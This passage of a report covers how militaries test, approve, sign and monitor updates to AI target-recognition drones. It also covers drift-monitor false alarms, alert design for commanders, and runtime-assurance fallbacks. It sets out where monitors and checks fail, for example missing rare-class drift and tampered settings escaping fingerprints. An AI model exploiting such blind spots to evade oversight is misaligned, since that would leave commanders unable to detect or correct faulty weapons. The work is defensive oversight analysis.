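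This saving depends on version 14's error rate staying the same. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, version 14 probably makes more errors now than in its tests. Reuse therefore works well for small routine updates but badly for urgent ones. The saving also shrinks as later versions differ more from version 14. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI warns more generally that rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

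Simulated encounters can also reduce the number of live trials. One way to count them is to give each a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective trials = live trials + w × simulated trials

If each simulated trial counts as half a live one (w = 0.5), then 300 live and 5,400 simulated trials count as 3,000 live trials, and weekly releases need only 15,600 live trials a year. But w is a judgement about how well the simulator reproduces the errors that matter. If it should have been 0.05, the same trials count as 570, and a perfect score supports an error-rate limit of only about 1 in 190. A simulator that engineers built from the training footage probably has the same gaps as the model. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly AI pilots after training them in simulation, to check how live flights differ from the simulator.

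### Silent running and the first few drones

In silent parallel running, often called shadow mode, the drone runs both versions on the same camera frames. Version 14 stays in control, while the drone only logs version 15's labels. This tests the new version on real glare, vibration and dirt without letting it cause harm.

Suppose the drones meet 2,000 vehicles in a week and the versions disagree on 60, which analysts can judge in an afternoon. Analysts should also check a random sample of the agreements, because two models trained on mostly the same pictures can make the same mistake. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, the week's footage contains only about four, so silent running can't replace the separate ambulance test.

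Running a new version alongside the old one, without giving it control, can't fully test a model that steers. If the new version had been in control, the drone might have turned towards a different vehicle, and every later video frame would have been different. A steering model therefore needs live trials with a pilot or operator ready to take over. Some drones have chips too weak to run two models at once. For these, engineers can run the new version on the ground using recorded video, although compression and lost signals may make the recordings differ from the original camera feed.

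After approval, a staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. For example, suppose a fleet has 200 reusable drones that each fly four times a day, and version 15 has a fault that appears on one flight in 100. If every drone gets version 15 at once, the fleet will have about eight faulty flights on the first day. If only five drones get it, there will be about one faulty flight every five days.

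However, a small release also takes longer to reveal the fault. The five drones need about 300 flights, or 15 days, for a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. A commander who widens the release after two days without a fault has little evidence that the fault is absent. Enlarging the release in steps, perhaps to 20 drones and then 60, accumulates flights faster while most of the fleet still runs the old version.

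The first drones to receive an update should fly where an error would do the least harm, with an operator confirming each target. A trial of five drones over empty fields provides no evidence about how the update performs over towns, so the approver should limit the wider release to the conditions the trial covered. If the drones share sightings, a trial of a few also can't show how the whole fleet will behave. During the changeover, drones running the old and new versions will react to each other's reports.

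Returning to version 14 should not need a new approval, since somebody has already approved it for this drone. But engineers should avoid replacing the camera in the same update as the model. If they change both and something goes wrong, they won't know which change caused it, and version 14 may not work properly with the new camera.

### How fast real programmes update

The quickest published update cycle comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 used as a test aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded AI software into it in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the programme made 21 test flights by September 2023 and then flew the jet against a crewed aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes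 to flight-critical software over those 21 flights, or nearly 4,800 per flight on average. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres, and the two aircraft later flew at each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

An Air Force Research Laboratory official said the X-62A team could update its AI pilots with data from one flight and fly the new versions within hours. The official credited the design of the jet's safety trip, which disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the pilots on board when the jet exceeds set limits. Because the trip works with any version of the software, the team could be less certain about each new one. This works for flying because instruments can measure height, speed and distance. No instrument on a drone can detect that a "tank" is really an ambulance, so the X-62A's cycle of a few hours is a poor guide to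 how quickly to update target recognition.

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) retrains the models that underwater drones use to find mines. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, describes the old process for one such drone, the Lionfish. Operators removed the software, mailed it to engineers and got it back six months later. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that at an exercise in autumn 2023 the Navy cut the time for a model update by 97 per cent, to a few days. Domino Data Lab, which leads the work, puts the new time at six days in *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*.

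In 2024, defence officials told Bloomberg that the drones could receive new models remotely when they surfaced and were already deployed in the Indo-Pacific. One reason for frequent updates is that mines look different against sand, rock and debris. The officials also said that AI had halved the time to search the seabed, and that missions took two fewer days and ten fewer sailors. Those gains come from using AI detection at all, so they don't show whether a model retrained in a week finds more mines than the one it replaced.

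Sailors still review the images before anyone acts on the model's output. They can reject a fish trap that the model has flagged as a mine, but they probably never see a mine that it has missed. If a new version of the mine detector no longer finds an older type of mine, the failure could therefore go unnoticed, so this is the regression to look for.

Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that AMMO's scope was expanding beyond mines. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reported that the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, during a fragile ceasefire with Iran. President Trump had said that the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week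 rather than a year. This was an example of what the software could do, not a report of an update the Navy had made in the strait. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify* reported that the Navy had also ordered more Lionfish drones, partly for mine detection. Nobody has published how many mines the drones found before and after an update.

The best wartime figure from 2025 for how long an update takes to prepare is still from Ukraine's Zvook microphone network, whose team needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone before updating the stations. Nobody has reported whether a few stations get each update first. The network would be well suited to testing updates, because a new model could run silently at every station while the old one continued to raise the alerts.

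The times from these programmes aren't directly comparable. The X-62A's few hours are the time between test flights, AMMO's six days cover deploying a model, and Zvook's week is mostly spent collecting data. None of these figures shows how long a person spent reviewing the result.

### Hurried approval and reviewers who cannot judge

The approver reviews one update a week, and most of them will be good. After 30 uneventful approvals, the approver may be tempted to sign the next one unread. The simplest protection is to make refusal the default, so that the drone keeps using version 14 if the deadline passes without a signature. If version 14 has become dangerous, the commander can immediately narrow the drone's task, for instance by restricting it to areas without civilian traffic, while the tests continue.

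If an emergency leaves time for only part of the procedure, the approver should narrow the release before cutting the protected-category tests. Version 15 could go first to drones whose operators confirm every target, and be allowed to attack on its own only after full testing. Regression tests and the ambulance test also take little time once the pictures exist, because a computer can label a thousand pictures in minutes. Collecting new pictures and waiting for enough flights take longer.

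A force can also measure how often its reviewers catch faulty updates. Testers could occasionally submit a version with a known fault, such as a model deliberately trained to miss ambulances, with the system set to block its release even if the approver accepts it. If reviewers stop seven out of ten such versions, a rough estimate is that review catches 70% of faulty updates.

Some reviewers may have enough time to review an update but lack the methods and tools to test it. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the Pentagon's developmental testing office, acknowledges that test methods and tools are still emerging and that the office has no formally approved policy yet. It also describes fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past". This is partly right, since models now change too often for one long test campaign. But each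 version can still stay fixed while people test it, and if it changed during testing, the results would not apply to the version that is fielded.

Reviewers can also miss a risk that falls outside each office's expertise. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot, although neither has examined whether a manipulated image could make it move dangerously. They propose an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about a system. For version 15, one claim might be that the drone will not attack ambulances in open country by day. The approver can ask how many ambulances the evidence covers, who photographed them and who disputes the claim, without understanding the network's layers.

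The named approver needs the authority to refuse an update and an incentive to refuse it when necessary. An officer whose performance rating depends on delivering updates quickly has an incentive to approve them. Someone from the testing organisation, or from the units that will be held responsible for a mistaken strike, would be a better choice, and should be advised by a technical expert who did not build the update.

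### The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction

The new procedures in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, focuses on the rules for AI-written code. Developers remain accountable for this code and must treat it as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

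The instruction covers all of the department's software, including firmware and embedded systems, with no exception for weapons. It exempts early research and prototypes, but only until the software enters acquisition or operational use. So if an AI coding assistant rewrites the drone code that handles the abort command, a person has to review and approve the change.

It is less clear whether the approval rule covers version 15. A training procedure produced its parameters, which affect safety, but the rule appears among provisions about AI that helps to write software. Most readers would probably apply it to a coding assistant's work and not to a retrained recogniser, though applying it to both would be safer.

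Another provision covers the recogniser more clearly. It requires the military services and agencies to set measurable performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. The instruction doesn't set the benchmarks, so a programme could choose overall accuracy alone, and the version that lost 17 ambulances would pass.

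The same document strongly favours speed. It tells teams to treat tests as continuous activities, "not final gates", and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Continuous testing is compatible with a final approval if the tests run automatically on every version and the approver sees the results. But a team that took "not final gates" literally might release version 15 while the ambulance test was still running, even though the instruction requires satisfactory benchmarks before deployment.

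Operational testers must accept validated automated tests and data from systems in use as evidence, if these are realistic enough. This supports reuse that could save most of the 156,000 trials. Under another rule, officials must accept shared evidence, such as security scans and records of how software was built, to avoid repeating assessments. This is sensible for cybersecurity, but a clean security scan doesn't show whether a model can recognise an ambulance. Under the instruction, software requirements must also address the ability to return to an earlier version, which supports step 10.

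The instruction makes the software acquisition pathway, a quicker process for buying and updating software, the preferred route for all military software. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* confirms that weapon systems and embedded software can use it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, point out that AI depends on changing data and models, which raises doubts about whether existing pathways can keep up. Besides the functions and delivery dates that an ordinary software contract can specify, a contract for a recogniser has to settle who owns future images.

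### When the contractor controls the data

Suppose the company that retrains version 15 also stores the training pictures, runs the regression tests and sends the army a report with the 94 per cent figure. The approver can't tell from that report that the system has become worse at recognising ambulances. Asking for results by category would help, but the company would still have chosen the pictures. Even an honest company might have no pictures of a local type of ambulance.

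The instruction requires contracts to give the government access to performance measurements and their supporting data, and calls for enough intellectual property rights to maintain and modify the software. "Supporting data" may not cover every training picture, because that provision mainly concerns how well development teams deliver software. The contract should therefore name the pictures, the labels, the test logs and each released set of parameters. Otherwise the army may be unable to retrain the model if the company fails, raises its price or refuses a request.

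Contractors have legitimate reasons to protect their methods, and the Pentagon's testing office says it wants to work with them while protecting intellectual property. The army can test a company's models without seeing how it trains them. It can keep a secret test set, run the compiled file on its own drones and give the company only the results for each category, with a few example pictures of each failure. It would then have to replace those pictures in the test set, because the company will train on them.

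These roles can overlap closely, as they do in AMMO. Domino describes its product as the platform on which the Navy can "train, govern, and field" its AI, and the software also lets the Navy monitor models in use. A single platform makes updates faster and keeps the records in one place, but the Navy may then depend on a supplier's software to judge models built with that software. The Navy should therefore be able to export the logs and repeat the tests elsewhere.

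## Telling commanders about emergent behaviour and changed code

A commander who plans to use loitering drones needs to know whether they are running the approved version and whether they still behave as they did in tests. A drone can pass one check and fail the other, so the commander needs two kinds of alert. A version alert means that the software or model differs from the approved one, and a behaviour alert means that the drone's inputs or actions are outside what testers examined.

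### Fingerprints and signatures

Each drone needs a version record that lists its recognition model, flight software, firing threshold, target library and map of protected sites, and who approved each of them and when. Kapusta and colleagues call for procedures to verify that all deployments run only the correct configurations, and to inform the relevant people of modifications and incidents. But if people fill in the record by hand, it shows only what they believe they loaded, which may not be what the drone is running.

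A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, identifies the model actually loaded on a drone. Before take-off, the drone computes its model's hash and compares it with the one the approver signed. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and its designers aimed to make it impractical to construct a second file with the same string.

Someone who can replace the model file may also be able to replace the stored fingerprint. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The approver uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint, and the drone uses a matching public key to check it. The public key can't create signatures, so an enemy who captures a drone still can't sign a different model. The protection fails if somebody steals the secret key or alters the checking software.

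A fingerprint covers only the files that went into it. If a crew lowers the firing threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 in a settings file, the model's fingerprint stays the same, so the settings need a signature too. A check before take-off also misses any change to the parameters in the drone's working memory during the flight, so a drone that learns in use has to repeat the check on its frozen parts. The parts that learn get a new fingerprint with every update. An alert each time would be useless, and it makes more sense to send one when those parts reach an approved limit.

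A matching fingerprint is no evidence that the drone still works properly. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would have passed a fingerprint check throughout its 100 hours of operation, while its range gate shifted by 687 m. The gun at the ammunition depot would have passed the same check before every shot it fired at a cargo drone.

A changed fingerprint can also be harmless, as when someone corrects the battery display. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that isn't happening, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they sound regardless of context. A version alert about the battery display would be a nuisance alarm. With separate signatures for the display, the targeting settings and the model, the alert could identify which part changed, and the commander would need to hear about only some changes.

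### A rule for unfamiliar inputs

Nobody has the true labels needed to measure accuracy during a mission, so monitors cannot base behaviour alerts directly on a fall in accuracy. They use substitutes, such as an unfamiliarity score for each picture. The redrawing error in the Navy prototype by Goodman and colleagues is one such score, and it tended to grow the further a digit's rotation lay outside the training range.

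A single unfamiliar picture means little, so a drift monitor usually counts them. Suppose that 5 per cent of vehicles in the drone's acceptance tests had an unfamiliarity score above 0.7. The monitor takes vehicles in batches of 50 and raises an alert if 7 or more in a batch score above 0.7. If the true share of unfamiliar vehicles is p, the chance of an alert is

P(alert) = sum over k from 7 to 50 of C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

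where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles from 50.

| Share of vehicles that look unfamiliar | Chance that a batch raises an alert |
|---|---|
| 5% (as in the tests) | 1% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 30% | Over 99% |

A count of unfamiliar vehicles across all types, like an overall accuracy figure, hides what happens to rare ones. If the enemy welds roofs onto many of its tanks, the monitor will probably detect the change within a batch or two. But if a local hospital repaints its ambulances, which make up one vehicle in 500, the share of unfamiliar vehicles rises only from 5 to about 5.2 per cent. The monitor will almost certainly miss that change, even if the drone now misclassifies every ambulance as a truck.

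A monitor can also compare a system's actions with an expected pattern. The depot gun gave each cargo drone a score of 0.94 for "attack drone", so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed the problem. If the gun normally fired twice a week, an alert on any second shot within an hour would have gone off after four minutes. A real raid would also set off this alert, so the crew would know only that the firing was unusual and would still have to find out whether the gun was making a mistake.

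*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes a similar distinction for inputs, calling a shift harmful only if it degrades the model's performance too much. For example, fresh snow can make every picture look unfamiliar without causing the model to mislabel any of them. Somebody usually has to check the labels on at least a sample of recent pictures to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

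### Experiments on monitors

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tested several ready-made shift detectors on aerial pictures. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98 per cent on pictures from its own collection to 84 per cent on pictures from another. Detectors that judged one picture at a time took less than 4 milliseconds per picture. But when the researchers set them to catch 95 per cent of the pictures from the new collection, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of those from the original one.

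Monitors that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 pictures generally did better, and larger batches helped. The study's timings leave out the wait for a batch to fill, which can take far longer than the computation. A batch of 64 takes about a minute to fill at one picture a second, but more than an hour if the system takes one picture per vehicle and sees 50 vehicles an hour.

Some monitors raise alerts even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing every day's batch from the same data as the reference. The Population Stability Index, a common industry measure, raised false alarms on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one variable at a time, raised false alarms on an average of less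 than half a day at every batch size, and detected drift on up to 90 per cent of the days when it was present.

Another method in the study raised just as few false alarms but detected almost no drift. A programme that chose its monitor by false-alarm rate alone could easily have picked that method. Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

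*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows why a test also needs a comparison stream with no shift in it. The classifier monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 test cases. But in 106 of them, it raised the alarm before the shift began or also raised one on the comparison stream. The researchers counted only the other 694, or 87 per cent, as detections.

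A monitor may also react more slowly after a long quiet period. Some monitors keep a running total of the evidence for a change, and that total can fall during weeks without one. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), a detector designed to limit this effect took 2.2 to 3.8 rounds longer to react each time the quiet period grew by a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, going from 10 quiet rounds to 1,000 would add about 10 to 18 rounds of delay. Testers who introduce a shift in the first minute will therefore underestimate the delay after a long quiet period.

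### Why most alerts from a good monitor can be false

Suppose an army operates 500 systems around the clock, and each drifts once per 1,000 hours on average. The monitor detects 99 per cent of drifts and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours without drift. This is about as accurate as the batch rule above if each drone sees 50 vehicles an hour and the shift is large.

true alerts per hour = 500 × 0.001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.5

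false alerts per hour = 500 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 5.0

The army gets about 5.5 alerts an hour, and only 9 per cent of them are true. Hours with drift are so rare that even a monitor with a 1 per cent error rate produces ten false alerts for each true one.

An analyst could reduce the number of false alarms by checking the pictures behind each alert. Suppose the analyst confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false ones. Or the army could raise the monitor's threshold so that the monitor detects only 90 per cent of drifts but gives a false alarm in just 0.1 per cent of hours.

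| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share true | Drifts missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 11.9 | 120 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Monitor and second check | 11.3 | 12 | 48% | 0.7 |
| Higher threshold | 10.8 | 12 | 47% | 1.2 |

Both changes remove nine-tenths of the false alerts, but both have drawbacks. With the second check, the army misses about five drifts a week instead of about one. If the analyst spends 10 minutes on each alert, 132 alerts a day take 22 hours of work, and a true alert may have to wait in a queue. The higher threshold needs no extra staff but misses more drifts, especially small ones. Under the batch rule, for example, raising the threshold from 7 unfamiliar vehicles to 8 would cut false alarms from about 1.2 to 0.3 per cent of batches, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a shift to 20 per cent from 90 to 81 per cent.

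The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. Another program examining the same glare-filled pictures might confirm half of the false alerts instead of a tenth, and only 16 per cent of the remaining alerts would be true.

Comparing neighbouring systems is an easier check. If 20 drones work in the same area and their false alarms are independent, three or more will raise a false alarm in the same hour only about once every 1,000 hours (six weeks). New camouflage would probably set off many of them at once. A sunset could also set off all 20, and waiting for three alarms would miss a dirty lens on one drone, so this check works best alongside individual alerts.

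### What a usable alert contains

A commander could receive the notice "Recognition model updated to version 15." It doesn't show whether anyone approved the update, which drones have it or whether the afternoon's plan still works. "Updated" also suggests an improvement, but the researcher Taniel Yusef told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that "every time you update something, you update the errors too."

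A usable alert answers six questions. The details below are invented.

| Question | Version alert | Behaviour alert |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The recogniser is version 15, but the approved one is version 14 | 16 of the last 50 vehicles looked unfamiliar; 2 or 3 would be normal |
| Since when? | Between 22:00 yesterday and 06:10 today | Between 13:05 and 14:00 |
| On which systems? | Drones 11 to 15 | Drones 3, 7 and 9, all north of the river |
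| Which mission assumption is affected? | That the drones recognise ambulances; this unit has no test results for version 15 | That the drones can tell tanks from tractors |
| What will the drones do next? | Stay on the ground | Keep searching, but attack only targets that an operator confirms |
| What can the commander order? | Reload version 14, which takes 10 minutes, or use other drones | Recall them, move them south of the river or let them continue |

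Commanders need to know when the behaviour started because the drones may have attacked something before the alert. That time is often hard to establish. *TRACE* (2026), a test dataset on people and automated controllers sharing a task, notes that systems typically log human actions, AI predictions and sensor readings separately and rarely align their times. If the drone's clock is three minutes off the operator's, investigators may misjudge whether a strike came before or after the change. The alert should therefore give a range, from the last normal check to the first abnormal one.

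The mission assumption is the hardest entry to fill in, because a monitor can detect that vehicles look unfamiliar but not how that affects the plan. Engineers and testers have to write down in advance which assumption each monitor's alert affects in each kind of mission. They could start from the model cards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which briefly describe a model's abilities and limits. If nobody knows which assumption is affected, the alert should state that.

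The last two entries keep the commander from having to guess what the drone will do by itself and which orders it can still carry out. What it does by itself depends on the fallback that the force chose before the mission. The list of possible orders should leave out any that the drone can no longer carry out, such as a recall when jamming has cut the link or the drone lacks the fuel to return.

### Who should receive which alert

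*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that the quality of oversight is limited by the human's capacity to perform it, and warns against routing work as if reviewers never tired. If the 500 drones belong to 25 units, each unit produces about five unfiltered alerts a day. After the second check, about one alert a day remains per unit, and roughly half of the remaining alerts are true.

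The operator should hear immediately about any alert, even an unconfirmed one, on a drone that could attack within the next few minutes. The message can be short, such as "Target labels unreliable. Confirm by eye." An operator with ten seconds can't read a full explanation, so the remaining details should be available on request.

The commander needs the full alert only when the problem affects a mission assumption or takes drones out of use. The operator should handle a dirty lens on one drone, but the same fault on eight drones may mean the unit can't carry out the plan. If a commander must decide before the second check is complete, the alert should be marked as unconfirmed and include the share of similar alerts that have proved true.

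Test staff should receive every alert, including the false ones, with the pictures and scores that triggered it. Only they can tell whether the monitor has become less reliable. They also need reports of drifts the monitor missed, since those don't appear in the alerts.

The lawyer should receive any alert about target labels, the search area or an unapproved version, because it could affect both the legal review of the weapon and the commander's assessment of the next attack. Alerts about a lens don't need to go to the lawyer. The lawyer should also receive a list of every engagement since the change began, with the original video, because the weapon's own log may repeat the mistake. Yusef warned the Lords committee of a case in which people on the ground report dead civilians while the weapon's record shows a correctly calculated military target.

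### How people respond to alerts

Commanders may believe an alert too readily or ignore it. Researchers have studied both tendencies in recent military experiments, but with advice about targets rather than warnings about drift.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, an estimated 8 per cent of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18 per cent of the public's.

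The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This information made almost no difference to the public's answers. The cadets' response supports including a monitor's track record in the alert, at least for trained officers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, close to the public's 45 per cent, and treat this as aversion to algorithms. The 44 per cent figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

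A larger study found stronger signs of distrust. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the system than when it came from an intelligence officer, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference, and the team found no sign that people deferred to the machine.

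Detail can therefore make people more willing to act on a machine's output. That helps if an alert is true, but a precise time, a map and a list of drones will also make a false alert more convincing. This is another reason to include how often such alerts turn out to be true.

Prompts don't necessarily improve judgement. In a simulated search for undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that rested participants mistook 82 per cent of non-targets for targets with automatic cues and 80 per cent without them. With cues, the error rate was 77 per cent for people who had first practised without them and 87 per cent for people who had them from the start. Crews might likewise benefit from learning to spot odd behaviour before they get a monitor that flags it.

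### Alert fatigue and missed alerts

Frequent false alarms can lead people to switch an alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fishing boat that flooded off Scotland in April 2016, drowning three men. The crew had switched off the boat's flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

The experimental evidence is less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that participants ignored both fairly reliable and unreliable warnings. Some of the earlier driving studies it reviews found that people complied less when false alarms were common, while others found little difference. So an army can't assume that cutting false alerts from 120 to 12 a day will make crews respond to the remaining alerts. It has to measure this, for example by inserting practice alerts and recording how many crews act on them and how quickly.

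Such a trial should last for weeks and assign each crew to one alert design or the other. If researchers instead decide at random for each decision whether to show an alert, the decisions with and without alerts come from the same people, who are already tired of alerts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses a mathematical model of alert fatigue to show that randomising each decision overestimates the benefit of a generally useful aid. In the model, the error in a long trial is largest for an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time.

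Missed alerts cause the opposite problem, because a crew that has learned to rely on the monitor may have stopped looking for drift. Even the best arrangement in the table misses a drift about every eight days. The software engineer Laura Nolan told the Lords committee that people are extremely poor supervisors of machines that are usually right, because the task is so boring. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Their own experiment couldn't measure the most dangerous error here, which is failing to act when no alert comes.

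### Late alerts

A drone that detects a shift at 14:00 but has no link until 14:40 delivers an alert that is 40 minutes old. The alert should show both times so the commander doesn't mistake an old problem for a new one. If several drones reconnect together, the display should start with those that can still attack.

A drone that sends nothing may be working normally or unable to report. Regular "no change" messages help distinguish the two, and the display should show a drone that misses several as "unknown" instead of leaving it green. However, an enemy can locate a drone by these transmissions. An enemy that uses decoys is also likely to use jamming, so alerts may be slowest to arrive when the drones most need checking.

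An alert can't change the attack of a one-way drone that is already out of contact. It can still help if another drone nearby detects the same shift, because the commander can then hold back the remaining launches.

### Behaviour that no monitor was built to recognise

Nolan also told the committee a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Two navy pilots were practising on a flight to another base, and one of them selected a dummy missile and fired. But a simple automatic system on the aircraft had detected a blockage in the firing tube, so it switched to another tube and launched a live missile. No file had changed, and the system switched tubes as its designers intended. Neither a fingerprint check nor a monitor for unfamiliar pictures would have raised an alert.

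Groups of drones present the same difficulty. When ten drones converge on a farm shed because each has accepted its neighbours' reports of a tank, every drone may be receiving familiar inputs and following its own rules. A monitor for the group could count the reports that no independent sighting supports. But someone has to foresee that pattern to write the rule, and emergent behaviour is by definition unforeseen.

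Crude measures of results can catch some of what specific monitors miss. An unusual number of shots, a sudden concentration of drones or an attack close to friendly troops should trigger an alert, whatever the cause. The limits for these alerts should be simple enough for a tired officer to remember, such as "more than three attacks in an hour" or "more than four drones within 500 metres of each other". They will trigger alerts during a real enemy offensive, when many attacks are normal, so the commander needs a way to acknowledge an alert without turning off the limit.

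People outside the weapon's crew may notice a problem first. At the depot, the evidence was a missing delivery and a cargo pilot's report of a lost signal. That pilot needs a number to call and someone to answer who can match the time of the loss with the gun's last shot. Callers should not have to choose a category such as "drift" or "software fault", because they may know only that something odd has happened.

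The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers could have a drone make an unexplained turn or attack an empty field during an exercise without warning the crew. If four crews out of ten notice nothing, the force knows it can't count on crews to catch what the monitors miss. It can then train them differently, or use the drone only where such a mistake would do little damage.

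## Limits and stopping procedures for when nobody can review

An alert helps only if somebody can act on it. Suppose jamming cuts the link to a loitering drone, and five minutes later its monitor flags half the vehicles below as unfamiliar. Nobody can receive the alert or call the drone back. The crew of a gun facing a salvo of rockets may have a working link but only seconds to judge each rocket. People therefore have to decide before the mission what the weapon may do by itself and what will make it stop.

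### Runtime assurance in aviation

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times, ordering the student to recover. During the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

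*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. A simple monitor, which engineers test separately, watches a complex controller that they can't fully verify. The monitor passes on the controller's commands until the aircraft nears a limit, then switches to a safe fallback. In the F-16 the complex controller was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

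The fallback can be much less capable than the main controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised main controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Like the safety trip on the X-62A test jet, the monitor works with any version of the controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with runtime assurance.

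### One switching decision

The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. For example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose a learning navigation model flies a quadcopter at 20 m/s towards the edge of its approved area. The fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², which takes

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m

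The monitor adds a margin of 5 m and checks every half second. When the drone is 70 m from the edge, the check runs as follows:

1. The navigation model requests another half second at 20 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates that the drone would then be 60 m from the edge.
3. Braking from there would take 55 m, including the margin, so the drone could still stop inside.
4. The monitor lets the command through.

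Half a second later the model outputs the same command. This time the command would leave the drone 50 m from the edge, which is less than 55 m, so the monitor rejects it and brakes. The drone stops 10 m inside the area. It had enough room to stop because the monitor had approved the previous command only after confirming that the drone could still brake in time half a second later.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can brake as hard as assumed. If a tailwind cuts braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 67 m to stop and ends up 7 m past the edge. Engineers therefore have to base the margin on the worst braking they expect, even though a larger margin leaves the drone less room to work in.

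The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the jet is clear of the ground. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control for good, and proposes a version that hands control back and retrains the controller while the system is in use. Automatic return is reasonable for a drone near a boundary, since instruments can confirm that the danger has passed. If a weapon has been mistaking tractors for tanks, a person should decide when to end the fallback, because no instrument can confirm that the mistakes have stopped.

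### Evidence from an F-16 and a satellite

In September 2024 a team tested a monitor on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flies AI pilots. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights, with a human pilot at the controls who deliberately tried to break the limits. The system mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

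command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

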